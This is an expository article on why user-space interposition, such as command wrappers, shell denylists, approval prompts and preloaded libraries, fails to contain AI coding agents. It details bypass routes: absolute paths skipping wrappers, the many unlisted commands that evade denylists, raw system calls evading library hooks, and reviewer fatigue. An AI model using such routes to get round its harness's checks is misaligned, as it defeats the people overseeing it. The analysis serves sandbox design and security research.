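# Why user-space interposition fails to contain a goal-directed software agent

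## What interposition is and what containment requires

Interposition means placing a checker between a program and a service it requests, so that the checker can inspect, change or refuse the request. The checker, or interposer, may be a script that stands in for a command, a library that loads ahead of the usual one, or a separate process that approves requests to the operating system. Programmers have used interposers for decades to debug software, record what it does and give old programs new features. Containment is a stricter aim, because it means keeping a program's effects within set limits whatever the program does.

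The difference has come to matter more in practice with AI agents, in which a language model issues commands and a surrounding program carries them out. Such an agent is goal-directed in the narrow sense that when one command fails, it often tries another way to reach the same goal.

### One request, from the agent to the kernel

A process is a running program with its own region of memory, which the processor keeps separate from the memory of other processes. Ordinary processes run in user space, where they can compute but cannot directly access a disk or a network card. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, controls those devices, along with files, network connections and the processes themselves. A process requests a service from the kernel by making a system call. It puts the service's number and arguments where the kernel expects them, then executes a special processor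 instruction that transfers control to the kernel. The kernel checks the request against its access rules, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the process. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes the operating system as authorizing requests from subjects (users and processes) to perform operations on objects (such as files and network sockets).

Most programmers make system calls by calling functions in a shared library, which then makes the system call. A shared library is a file of code that many programs load into their own memory when they start. People and agents usually start programs through a shell, which reads a line of text, works out which program it names, and runs that program. The shell finds the program by searching an ordered list of directories, called the command search path, and taking the first match.

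Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a text file. The model only produces text, so it cannot open the file itself. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) use "harness" for the software layer that mediates between the model and its environment. The model emits a tool call. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes this as the step that turns free-form output into something a machine can execute. Here the tool is a shell, and its argument is a one-line command that prints the file.

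The harness can first interpose before the command runs, when it holds the command as a string and can compare it with rules. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval among the gates that a harness may apply at this point. The simplest rule is a denylist, where the harness refuses anything on the list and permits everything else.

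If the command passes, the shell receives it and looks up the program's name. An administrator can put a command wrapper in a directory early on the search path. The shell then starts the wrapper instead of the real program, and the wrapper examines the arguments and decides whether to run the real one.

The real program starts, loads its libraries and calls the library function for opening a file. An interposer can work here too, inside the program's own memory, by substituting its own function for the library's. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), a technical report on the debugging tool rr, calls this a common technique. It relies on dynamic linking, the step that connects a program's calls to the library functions they name. The report also describes a lower-level variant, in which rr rewrites the program's machine code as it runs. On the x86 processors in most desktop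 computers, the instruction that makes a system call is only two bytes long, so rr replaces both it and the instruction after it with a call into rr's own interception code.

A request can also be intercepted below the library, once it leaves the program as a system call. Most operating systems have a tracing facility, intended for debuggers, that pauses a process at each system call and wakes a second process, the tracer, which can read the request and interfere with it. Alternatively, a small hook inside the kernel can catch the call, pause the caller and let a user-space process decide how to handle the call. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes, presents this split between kernel and user space as a common design pattern. The user-space part is easier to develop and configure, and its bugs do less damage. The kernel part has direct access to kernel state that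 ordinary processes can't see.

If nothing has refused the request by now, the kernel opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program uses to refer to the open file. The program reads the text and prints it, and the harness captures the output and includes it in the model's next input.

What an interposer can learn depends on the layer where it runs. The harness sees a whole command and perhaps the user's instruction, but only as a description of what will happen. An interposer at the system call sees an operation that is about to take effect, but little of its context. For example, the MIT notes explain that whether opening file "x" is acceptable depends on the process's working directory, and whether a memory address is acceptable depends on what the caller has stored there. An interposer near the kernel has to reconstruct those facts.

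### From extending systems to confining programs

Interposition at the system call began mainly as a way to add features. *Interposition Agents* (Jones, 1993) presented a toolkit for writing code that sits between unmodified programs and the operating system. (Jones calls the interposer the "agent", the reverse of current usage.) One example changed the apparent time of day for the programs under it, using only 35 statements of new code on top of the toolkit, and another merged several directories into one apparent directory. Jones also suggested a protected environment that would limit what untrusted and possibly malicious programs could do without letting them detect the limits. But in the toolkit as built, the interposer occupied the same memory as the program it served, which is harmless when adjusting a clock but a problem when the program is hostile.

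*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, built solely to confine programs. Web browsers of the time passed downloaded documents to helper programs such as the PostScript viewer ghostscript. PostScript is a full programming language, ghostscript had more than 60,000 lines of code, and a malicious document could use the viewer to read or overwrite the user's files. Rewriting every helper was impractical. Changing the kernel would have required an administrator's cooperation, and a mistake could have exposed the entire machine. Goldberg and colleagues therefore built a checker that any user could run.

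Their design rests on one assumption, that a program can do little harm if something suitably restricts its access to the operating system. It follows that the program may do as it likes inside its own memory, and from this they concluded that the checker must live somewhere else, in a separate process. On the Solaris operating system, a request went through Janus as follows:

1. The helper program runs at full speed until it makes a system call that Janus monitors. The operating system puts the program to sleep and wakes the Janus process.
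2. Janus reads which call the program attempted and with what arguments.
3. Janus consults its policy modules for that call. Each module can allow the call, deny it or offer no comment. A later, more specific module normally overrides an earlier one, and if no module has explicitly allowed the call, Janus denies it.
4. If the answer is yes, Janus wakes the program and the call proceeds. If the answer is no, Janus wakes the program with an instruction to abort the call, and the program receives an error code.
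5. Janus goes back to sleep until the next monitored call.

When the helper program started a child process, Janus made a copy of itself to trace the child. Janus intercepted only some system calls. A process cannot read a file that it has not opened, so Janus checked the opening and let later reads and writes through. That choice is a large part of why ghostscript and a video player showed no significant slowdown in the Janus paper's tests.

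Debugging facilities proved a poor foundation for security work, and later versions of Janus moved the interception into the kernel. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the rebuilt system, which has a kernel module and a user-level program. When the confined process tries to open a file, a hook at the kernel's entry point diverts the request to the module. The module puts the process to sleep and notifies the user-level program, which fetches the details, checks them against its policy and reports a decision. The kernel then resumes the call or returns an error. Linux now includes a similar mechanism as a standard feature, described in the manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page. A filter blocks the calling thread inside the kernel, a supervisor process receives a notification and inspects the request, and a response unblocks the thread. The page warns that the mechanism is "explicitly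 not intended as a method implementing security policy", because the pause allows races.

Agent harnesses have revived interposition, now at the top of the software stack. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a review for the security company NCC Group, Plaskett (2026) observes that the model selects which tool call to emit, so the harness has to stop dangerous ones. Harnesses usually do this with rules that allow a tool call, refuse it or refer it to the user. Users who are asked too often start approving requests without reading them, and Plaskett attributes the adoption of operating system sandboxes in these products partly to that fatigue. Researchers have also begun to interpose on the harness itself. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe Agency, a platform they built to save money by monitoring and altering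 what passes through existing harnesses. Their techniques cut the cost of agent runs by up to 35%.

### Accidents, records and containment

Jones's clock, rr, Janus and Agency all intercept requests, but for different purposes, and a design that works well for one purpose may be useless for another.

Preventing accidents is the least demanding of these jobs. A wrapper that asks for confirmation before a mass deletion is useful if it catches the common mistakes of people and programs, even if it misses unusual forms of the same request. Accident prevention was the state of the art when *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained to the US Air Force why its computers could not safely hold secrets of different grades. The designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, Anderson wrote, so the existing controls were there "to contain accidents or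 errors".

Recording tools such as rr have to meet a different standard, fidelity, which means capturing enough of a cooperative program's behavior to replay it. Nobody is trying to deceive the tool, so it can use fast methods with known gaps as long as something else fills them. rr's library handles only the most common system calls and leaves the rest to Linux's slower tracing facility. *System Call Interposition Without Compromise*, by Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues, rates mechanisms on how much the interposer can do, whether it catches every system call, and how fast it runs. The tracing facility is powerful and complete but slow. Small filters inside the kernel are complete and fast but can do little; for instance, they cannot read the memory that a system call's argument points to. Rewriting the program in advance is fast and flexible but misses system calls in code that the program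 loads or generates later. Jacobs and colleagues built a hybrid that scores well on all three measures, but they state that it gives no security guarantee against an attacker who tries to make system calls undetected. These claims are compatible because catching every system call from a program that leaves the interposer alone is a weaker property than catching every call from one that interferes with it.

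Recording falls into the harder category when the record is used as a defense. An intrusion detector watches system calls for signs of attack but blocks nothing. Garfinkel argues that it is in some ways worse off than a sandbox. The tricks that defeat a sandbox can also hide an attack from a detector, but only the sandbox can refuse calls that would make later ones hard to interpret.

Containment has to hold for every program, including one written to defeat the checker. Success on ordinary work is therefore little evidence of containment, and even a failed deliberate attack is weak evidence. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" that the military employed to break into its own systems. Every known team had succeeded, but if one had failed, the only sound conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown.

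Agent harnesses often combine these aims in one product, and their labels do not make the distinction clear. Gertler and colleagues separate the permission model, which determines what the agent may do without asking, from the sandbox, which sets the boundary the system can enforce. Each can fail while the other works. An agent can destroy files inside an intact sandbox because nobody required approval, and a cautious approval policy cannot stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. For this reason, they object to disclosures that report a single "security layer".

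### What a reference monitor demands

Anderson's answer to the malicious user was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. In the 1972 study, Anderson required an implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that people can be sure their analysis and testing are complete.

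An interposer is tamper-proof if the program it controls cannot change the checking code or the data and policy that code uses, and cannot switch the checker off. Janus met much of this requirement by running as a separate process on a system where a traced program could not end its own tracing. A substitute library function has no such protection because, according to the MIT notes, nothing isolates a library from the rest of the program that loads it.

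Always being invoked is a demand about routes. It is easy to satisfy for the request the designer had in mind and difficult for every other request with the same effect. The places where an interposer can sit differ sharply in this respect:

| Place of the interposer | Where its code runs | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Command text | The harness | A tool call from the model |
| Command name | A process that the shell starts | The shell's lookup of that name on the search path |
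| Library | The memory of the checked program | A call to the replaced function |
| Rewritten program code | The memory of the checked program | An instruction that the rewriter has found and replaced |
| Tracing process | A separate process | A system call by the traced process |
| Kernel hook with a user-space decision maker | The kernel and a separate process | A system call that the hook covers |

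A tracer or a kernel hook responds to the system call itself, which is the only way a process can request a file from the kernel. A text filter, a wrapper or a library function responds to something that usually comes before the system call, but the program determines whether it always does.

Anderson's 1972 study concluded from this requirement that if a system suspends checking for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Its example was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, which looked like a reference monitor. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating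 system as the checker would not have solved the problem, because the checker would then have contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. By the same reasoning, a harness that lets one capable program run unexamined adds that program to its own trusted core.

Being small is the requirement that interposers seem to meet most easily. Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, compared with 60,000 for ghostscript. Yet a short program can depend on many facts about the system beneath it. Garfinkel describes an error in how Janus tracked a process's network connections, which let a malicious process break certain policies. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had read it, but the error survived for years until a rewrite exposed it. A reviewer could read all of Janus in an afternoon or two, but to tell whether it was correct, they also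 had to know every system call that could alter the state it tracked. I would count that knowledge as part of what Anderson wanted someone to be able to check.

A system call wrapper looks enough like a reference monitor to mislead specialists, but the wrapper and the kernel read each request separately, and the request can change between the two readings. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that such races defeated several real systems. The paper prints diagrams of the two designs side by side, with access requests passing through a reference monitor to resources and system calls passing through a wrapper to the kernel's services. The diagrams match, which the caption calls a "misleading visual congruence", but they don't show when each request is read. Wrappers of the kind Watson studied also appear to meet all of Anderson's criteria: they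 run with the kernel's protection, sit in the path of every system call, and avoid complicated changes to the kernel. Those wrappers had their hooks inside the kernel, so a checker that runs wholly in user space can hardly have a better claim to be a reference monitor.

### Software that tries another way

Gertler and colleagues define an agent as a system based on a language model that selects and executes actions through a harness. This definition does not attribute wishes to the software, and we do not need to do so to explain why refusal affects an agent differently from an ordinary program. In the agent loop described in *SafeHarness* (2026), a proposal for a security architecture, the harness presents a context *c*ₖ to the model *M* at step *k* and receives a response *r*ₖ = *M*(*c*ₖ). If the response contains a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the result to the next context,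 *c*ₖ₊₁. When a harness adds a refusal to the context in the same way, the refusal becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next command.

That next command is often a different one, because agents are useful for their ability to find another way to complete a task. Park and colleagues ran several models on 100 programming and terminal tasks under four harnesses. One harness had no system prompt and offered only a shell and a tool for submitting the answer. The models did about as well with it as with full commercial harnesses. Where a specialized tool was missing, they chained shell commands or wrote a script to do the job. The experiment shows that current models readily find substitutes for missing tools, but it involved no security controls, so it does not measure how often an agent works around a prohibition.

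On Solaris, a call denied by Janus returned an error code that some programs treat as a temporary interruption, and those programs would repeat the call indefinitely. Goldberg and colleagues therefore made Janus kill a program after 100 consecutive denials of the same call with the same arguments, on the assumption that it could make no further progress. An agent that changes its request after each refusal would never trigger this rule.

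## Filters on the names and text of commands

A command wrapper acts on a command's name, and a harness rule usually acts on its text. Both are popular because anyone can add one in a few minutes without changing the operating system. But they identify a request by its wording, so the same request worded differently may get through.

### How a shell finds a program

POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, specifies how a shell picks the program to run (The Open Group, 2024). The shell first expands the line, replacing variables and other shorthand with the text they stand for, then takes the first word of the result as the command name. What the shell does next depends on whether that name contains a slash, which separates directories in a file's path.

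Oregon State University's *Command Execution* explains that when a command name contains no slash, the shell first checks its built-in commands and any user-defined functions, and searches the command search path only if none of them matches. Through this search, the shell finds a wrapper with that name in a directory early in the path.

If a command name contains a slash, the shell treats it as a file's location and runs that file without searching for it. Such a name is usually an absolute path, which gives the file's location starting from the top of the file system. When a command uses the absolute path to the real program, the shell runs that program directly, so the wrapper never runs.

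POSIX requires this behavior, and the manuals of individual shells, such as GNU's *Command Search and Execution* and Zsh's *Command Execution*, describe the same rule. Scripts rely on it when they need one particular copy of a program. Wrappers usually rely on it too, because a wrapper must start the real program once it has approved a request, and a search for the short name would find the wrapper again.

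A program can skip the PATH search, so a wrapper that relies on it fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. The wrapper can still catch ordinary mistakes.

### What the manuals of restricted shells and sudo warn about

Shell developers tried long ago to make the search compulsory. GNU's *The Restricted Shell*, a section of the Bash manual, describes a mode in which Bash rejects command names that contain slashes. The mode also prevents users from changing directory or altering the variable that holds the search path, since a user who could alter the path could remove the wrapper's directory from it. According to O'Reilly's *Restricted Shells*, the Bourne shell of Unix Version 7 already had an undocumented restricted mode.

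Restricted mode solves the problem of absolute paths, but only for lines that the restricted shell itself interprets. O'Reilly notes that the restricted shell calls an unrestricted one to run scripts, and that administrators seldom use restricted shells because they are hard to set up correctly. GNU's developers describe the mode as only one part of a restricted environment. They advise pairing it with a search path limited to a few verified commands, and point readers to jails, zones and containers, where the operating system sets the limits.

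Sudo lets administrators grant a user the right to run certain commands with another account's privileges, often those of the root account, which has full control of the system. An administrator can write a rule that permits every command except some named ones. In the June 2025 edition of the manual distributed by Arch Linux, sudo's developers warn that subtracting commands in this way is "generally not effective" and that such restrictions are "advisory at best". They explain that the rule identifies a program by its name and location, so a user who may run everything else can also run the same program under a different name, or a new program that does the same job.

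Administrators have known for decades that sudo rules allowing every command except a listed few are unreliable. Long (2002), in *the !*, a message to the sudo users' mailing list, quoted a security document that gave this warning and asked how else to write the rule. The manual text for an older version of sudo, in a patch from CentOS, warns that permitting "all but a few" commands rarely works as intended. ATO Pathways publishes a security audit rule that flags any excluded command in a sudo configuration. The audit rule has no automatic repair because deleting the exception would not make the configuration safer, so the administrator has to rethink which commands to allow.

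Unlike with the wrapper, a user gains nothing by bypassing sudo, because only sudo can grant the extra privilege. Yet denylists fail in sudo too, so moving the check to a place where bypassing it brings no benefit would not by itself make a denylist work.

### Rules match text, operations change the system

Agent harnesses again use lists of exceptions. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a common arrangement of three lists. The denylist takes precedence over the allowlist, and any command that matches neither goes on an ask-list, to be referred to the user or, in some products, to a second language model.

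Chen and Lin formalize what a denylist can and cannot do. A deny-rule is a function *r*(*c*, *a*) that returns true or false for a command *c* with arguments *a*. A denylist *L* blocks a command if at least one of its rules returns true. An operation, by contrast, is a function *o*: *S* → *S* on the possible states of some part of the system, such as its files. A command performs the operation if running it takes the system from state *s* to state *o*(*s*).

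Using these terms, they define two ways for a denylist to deal with an operation:

- The list fully blocks an operation if it blocks every available command, with every choice of arguments, that performs the operation.
- The list incompletely blocks an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation and misses at least one other.

Neither definition covers operations that the list does not address at all. Chen and Lin exclude these operations because they assume that whoever wrote the list did not want to forbid them.

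The rule examines only the words of a command, while the operation it is meant to forbid concerns the state of the machine. For the rule to cover the operation, its author has to know in advance every combination of command and arguments that has the forbidden effect. There are a great many, because programs written for unrelated purposes share basic functions such as reading a file. Two commands can even make different system calls and still leave the system in the same final state. None of these combinations needs a software flaw to work. The set of commands also differs between machines, so installing a new package can make a complete list incomplete.

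### What 1,709 denylists missed

To find out how often this happens, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public projects on GitHub. The lists were for three agents: Claude Code (1,000), OpenCode (573) and Codex (136). The study covered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing access permissions, and changing the owner or group.

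The tool ShellSieve gave a language model the documentation for each command on a reference machine and prompted it to identify which of the seven operations the command could perform alone. ShellSieve then tested each proposal in a sandbox containing marked files. For example, a command counted as reading a file only if a secret marker in the file appeared in the command's output. When a proposal failed, ShellSieve returned the error to the model, which could revise the proposal up to five times. ShellSieve applied the same procedure to the commands on each denylist to establish which operations the list blocked. Comparing the two sets of results showed which unblocked commands performed a blocked operation.

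Running the commands makes the results more trustworthy. A model can easily invent a capability that a command doesn't have, but an invented capability would not produce the marked effect. The errors are therefore mainly omissions. The model surely failed to propose some working commands, and the study excluded combinations of commands, so the real gaps are probably larger than the measured ones.

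Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked it did so incompletely. The count of missing commands is more informative, because a list that misses one obscure command and a list that misses two hundred are equally "incomplete". Chen and Lin report how many commands an author would have to add to block each operation fully on the reference machine:

| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Lowest and highest |
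|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200 to 222 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5 to 106 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63 to 180 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38 to 58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27 to 40 |
| Change access permissions | 3 | 1 to 13 |
| Change owner or group | 11 | 7 to 12 |

These numbers differ by a factor of about seventy. Few programs change a file's permissions, so a careful author might well list them all, but no one is likely to maintain a list of more than two hundred commands that can read a file. Even with a complete list, blocking every command on it would make the agent much less useful, because developers need many of them every day.

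Projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, had the lowest share of incomplete lists in four of the seven operations, but the share was at least 44.4% in every group of projects. Only 11 lists came from these popular projects, which is too few to say much about whether more attention produces better lists.

Chen and Lin also have to infer what each list's author wanted to forbid. They treat every operation that a list blocks in some form as one its author meant to block, and they acknowledge that only interviews could settle the question. The assumption is reasonable for a list that names several ways to read a password file, but weaker for a rule against one drastic kind of deletion. The author of such a rule may only have wanted to prevent a disastrous slip, and may be happy for the agent to delete single files by other means. Some of the "incomplete" lists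 probably do the limited job their authors intended. Lecturers at UT Austin teach students to see deny patterns as "guardrails against accidents".

The numbers have three further limits. All of the measurements come from one standard Debian Linux installation. A stripped-down machine would offer fewer alternatives, and a developer's own laptop might offer more. The study leaves out network operations, so it has no figures for rules meant to stop an agent from sending data elsewhere. Chen and Lin also assume an adversary who knows the denylist and dictates the agent's commands, for instance through instructions planted in a web page that the agent reads. Such an adversary needs only one missed command to get past the denylist. The results do not show how likely an agent with an ordinary task is to come across a missed command after a refusal.

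The results suggest that an agent can find an alternative to a blocked command with little time or money. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, using a commercial model with its default settings and ordinary documentation. An agent that can try again needs only one alternative that the filter's author missed.

### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. The simplest is that the people who write denylists haven't heard of some commands. If so, obscure commands should get past denylists more often than familiar ones. Chen and Lin ranked commands by popularity, using a survey of the software that Debian users install, and estimated how the chance of getting past a denylist changed with rank. For most operations, less popular commands were clearly more likely to get past, but for deletion there was almost no relationship.

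Another possible explanation is that list authors deliberately leave out versatile commands because they have innocent uses as well as the forbidden one. Commands that performed several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that performed only one. Chen and Lin take this as confirmation, but they added up the lists across all seven operations, so a command that performs more operations had more chances to get past a list. The same pattern could appear even if no author had made a deliberate exception.

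The last explanation was that a command's ability might not be obvious from its apparent purpose, so a denylist author who knew the command would still overlook that ability. Chen and Lin tested this with TLDR pages, which are short summaries of common uses written by volunteers. Among commands whose summary mentioned the operation, 40.1% were validated ways past a denylist, compared with 5.7% of the rest. They rejected the explanation and concluded that most of the missed commands are openly documented. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because a command whose summary mentions reading files is more likely to be able to read files, and a low rate in a much larger group could still account for most of the gaps. It does show that everyday documentation would reveal many of the commands that denylist authors overlook. People rarely read the summaries of hundreds of commands before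 writing a settings file, but a language model may have been trained on all of them.

### Allowlists

The obvious fix is to use an allowlist, which permits the commands its author has named and refuses the rest or refers them for approval. The author's ignorance of a command is then much less dangerous, because the command does not run by default. An allowlist is less convenient, but its author soon learns of an omission because useful work stops, whereas an omission from a denylist produces no sign until something has gone wrong.

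But an allowlist made of text patterns can still permit more than its author intended. In an example from the sudo manual, a rule that seems to let operators read only certain log files also lets them read the file that holds the system's password data. This happens because sudo compares a command's arguments with the rule as one continuous string, so a wildcard can match across the spaces between arguments. Sudo's developers recommend stricter patterns that exclude spaces, and for anything complicated they suggest handling the arguments in a separate script.

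Users also tend to widen their allowlists until they permit almost any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule of their own that allowed some shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed a whole programming-language interpreter, which in practice permits almost as much because an interpreter can run whatever code the agent gives it.

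Anthropic responded by setting such rules aside in auto mode, where a language model reviews actions in place of the user. The harness therefore needs a list of rules that are too broad, which is itself a kind of denylist. Anthropic concedes in an earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found an omission in the harness's list and reported it to Anthropic.

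An allowlist is strongest when it is short and each permitted command does one narrow thing. Such a list suits a job like running a fixed set of tests, but it suits a general programming agent much less well, because the agent mostly runs commands that nobody anticipated.

### Resolving the name before checking it

A checker can also resolve a command name to a file and apply its rules to that file. Sudo works roughly this way, since its rules identify programs by full path. The short name and the absolute path then lead to the same decision, so using the absolute path doesn't bypass the check as it does with a wrapper. An administrator can also add a digest, a short value that sudo computes from the file's contents. If someone modifies the file, the digest no longer matches and sudo won't run it. The manual uses this for a backup script in a directory where the user could otherwise have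 replaced the script.

Path resolution must be complete to be useful. Sudo offers a faster matching option that does not resolve paths relative to the current directory. Its developers warn that administrators can't reliably exclude commands by pattern when using this option. They also warn that when a rule matches a program by pattern, the file may change between sudo's check and when the program runs.

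A harness is less able than sudo to resolve command names, because it receives the line before the shell has interpreted it. Under POSIX, the shell expands the line before determining the command name, and the result depends on the variables, functions and search path in force at that moment. The harness would have to predict that result correctly, while a check on the later request to execute a file would not.

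Even perfect name resolution identifies only which program will run. Chen and Lin assumed that every rule matched flawlessly, so the gaps they counted come from commands that the rules did not cover. Resolving names would therefore not reduce the average of 217 file-reading commands missing from the rules. Resolution handles wrappers well, and with an allowlist it gives real assurance of a program's identity, but it adds almost nothing to a denylist.

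### Asking a person

With three lists, a command that the denylist misses does not necessarily run. Unless the allowlist covers it, the command goes to the ask-list, where a person can refuse it. This is an important objection to reading Chen and Lin's percentages as alarming, because a gap in the denylist matters only to the extent that the review behind it is unreliable.

They reply by pointing to approval fatigue, the habit Plaskett described of approving requests without reading them. They cite Anthropic's engineering article, which says users accept 93% of permission prompts, and conclude that the ask-list largely turns into an allowlist. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97%. Neither figure alone proves inattention, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

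In a later, stronger study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers' own projects were not at risk, so people protecting their own files might refuse more often. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. Still, even a refusal rate several times higher would be too low to rely on for containment.

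According to the same article, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, which its user can judge well. A permission prompt shows a command, and a reviewer who doesn't know the command can judge it no better than whoever left it off the denylist. The ignorance that Chen and Lin detected in the lists probably affects approvals too. Human review makes up for unlisted commands only if the requests are few and the reviewer can tell what each would do.

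Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, a language model that Anthropic instructs to judge actions by their real effect rather than by the text of the command. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade it into a bad decision. In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

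The earlier engineering article reports a less favorable test, on 52 actions in which an agent had actually gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. A denylist, by contrast, cannot recognize a command's effect at all. Chen and Lin object that a model judge still reasons from the command string, and that it can hallucinate or be misled by text written to deceive it. A classifier that catches most dangerous commands is a large improvement on tired users, but a 17% miss rate is far from Anderson's standard for a reference monitor.

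A person or a model decides whether to allow a command before it starts. The UT Austin lecturers point out that permission rules of this kind govern the tool call but do not constrain what the process does once it is running.

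## Interposers that live inside the program they check

To check what a running program does, a designer has to put the interposer closer to it, and the closest place is the program's own memory. An in-process interposer can read whatever the program can read, needs no second process, and adds very little delay to each request, but the program can usually access the interposer's memory as well.

### How a preloaded library replaces a standard function

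When a program starts, the dynamic linker looks up the names of the functions it calls and finds their code in shared libraries. Library preloading makes the linker search extra libraries before the usual ones. On Linux and Solaris, a user can name these extra libraries in an environment variable, a text setting that a process normally passes to the programs it starts. If an extra library has a function with the name the linker is looking up, the program calls that function instead of the standard one.

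Kuperman and Spafford (1998), in *Generation of Application Level Audit Data via Library Interposition*, used preloading to collect security records from programs that kept none. A substitute function could read or alter a call's arguments, pass the call to the real function or withhold it, and change the result. The library could also record earlier calls and so detect risky sequences, such as opening a file and then changing the permissions of whatever file now had that name. They found two unreported flaws of this kind, one in the text editor Vim and one in the GNU program for copying files, without needing either program's source code. They said the library was meant to produce audit data, not to guarantee security.

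Engineers still use preloading for programs that don't try to bypass it. For example, *Fine-Grained Computation Offload for Off-the-Shelf Servers in Tens of Lines* (2026) describes a preloaded library that replaces the standard thread and input/output functions so that an unmodified server handles its connections on lightweight threads.

### Why a program can do without the function

A program can open a file without calling a library function. A programmer can write the steps of the system call directly into the program, and Linux will carry out the request just the same.

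Some earlier interposition tools replaced functions in the standard C library. In *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, Jain and Sekar (2000) acknowledged that this method was easy to build and very efficient, but judged it "not suitable for security-related applications" such as intrusion detection and confinement, because a program can bypass the library and make the system call by a lower-level route. They put their own monitor in a separate process, as the Janus designers had, although this was slower. On a heavily loaded web server, interception increased running time by 35%.

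The Janus designers raised a related objection, which Kuperman and Spafford repeat. A programmer can copy the library functions into the program file at build time, which is called static linking. The dynamic linker then has no names to look up, so preloading has no effect.

Both objections concern what a programmer might do on purpose, but preloading also misses system calls from programs that use only standard functions. *zpoline* (Yasukata, Tazaki and colleagues, 2023) explains that glibc, the usual C library on Linux, makes many of its system calls from internal functions whose names are invisible outside the library. A preloaded library can replace only the visible functions. To catch the remaining calls, its author would have to replace the larger functions that contain them, and so rewrite a large part of glibc.

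These gaps also rule out some uses unrelated to security. Yasukata and colleagues wanted to run existing servers on network software outside the kernel. If such a server opens a connection through that software and the interposer misses a later call on that connection, the kernel receives a file descriptor that it did not issue, and the server behaves unpredictably.

### Rewriting the instruction itself

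Every ordinary request to the kernel goes through a system call instruction, so an interposer can target that instruction instead of the function around it. Binary rewriting replaces the system call instructions in a program's machine code with jumps into the interposer. The interposer then runs whether the replaced instruction was in a visible library function, a hidden one or the program itself.

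Intercepting calls inside the program is attractive because it is fast. A separate tracing process, like the one in Janus, requires a switch to the tracer and back for every call it intercepts. Yasukata and colleagues found that intercepting one trivial system call took 31,201 nanoseconds with a tracer, 41 with their rewriting tool zpoline, and 6 with a preloaded library. When they ran the data store Redis on a user-space network stack, tracing reduced the number of requests Redis could serve by 98.8% compared with preloading, while zpoline reduced it by 5.2%.

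Replacing a system call instruction with a jump is difficult because the instruction occupies only two bytes, while a jump to an arbitrary address normally needs at least five. Yasukata and colleagues explain that Detours, an older rewriting tool, makes room by also overwriting the code that follows, but the program can then misbehave if another part of it jumps into the overwritten code.

zpoline gets round the problem with a trick. By convention, a program puts the number of the system call it wants in a particular register, one of the processor's small storage slots, just before making the call. There is a two-byte instruction that means "call the code at the address in this register", and zpoline puts it in place of the system call instruction. System call numbers are small (the highest in Linux 5.15 is 448), so the call always lands near the very beginning of the program's memory. zpoline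 fills that area with instructions that do nothing, followed by a jump to the interposer. Wherever the call lands, the processor runs through the remaining do-nothing instructions and arrives at the interposer. The register still holds the number, so the interposer can tell which system call the program was making.

zpoline scans the program's code once, before its main function starts, so it misses any code that the program loads or generates later. Jacobs and colleagues built lazypoline, the hybrid that the first section mentioned, to close this gap. It relies on Syscall User Dispatch, a Linux feature that stops a system call at the kernel's entrance and sends a signal back to the process that made it. lazypoline's signal handler deals with the call and rewrites the instruction responsible. The next time the program reaches that instruction, it goes directly to the interposer and skips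 the slow detour through the kernel.

To test this, they added one system call to a small program and ran it under a compiler that generates machine code at run time. lazypoline recorded the call, but zpoline missed it. The extra coverage slowed real servers only slightly. In the worst single-worker test, the web server nginx kept 94.7% of its normal throughput, although that configuration does not save all of the processor's registers.

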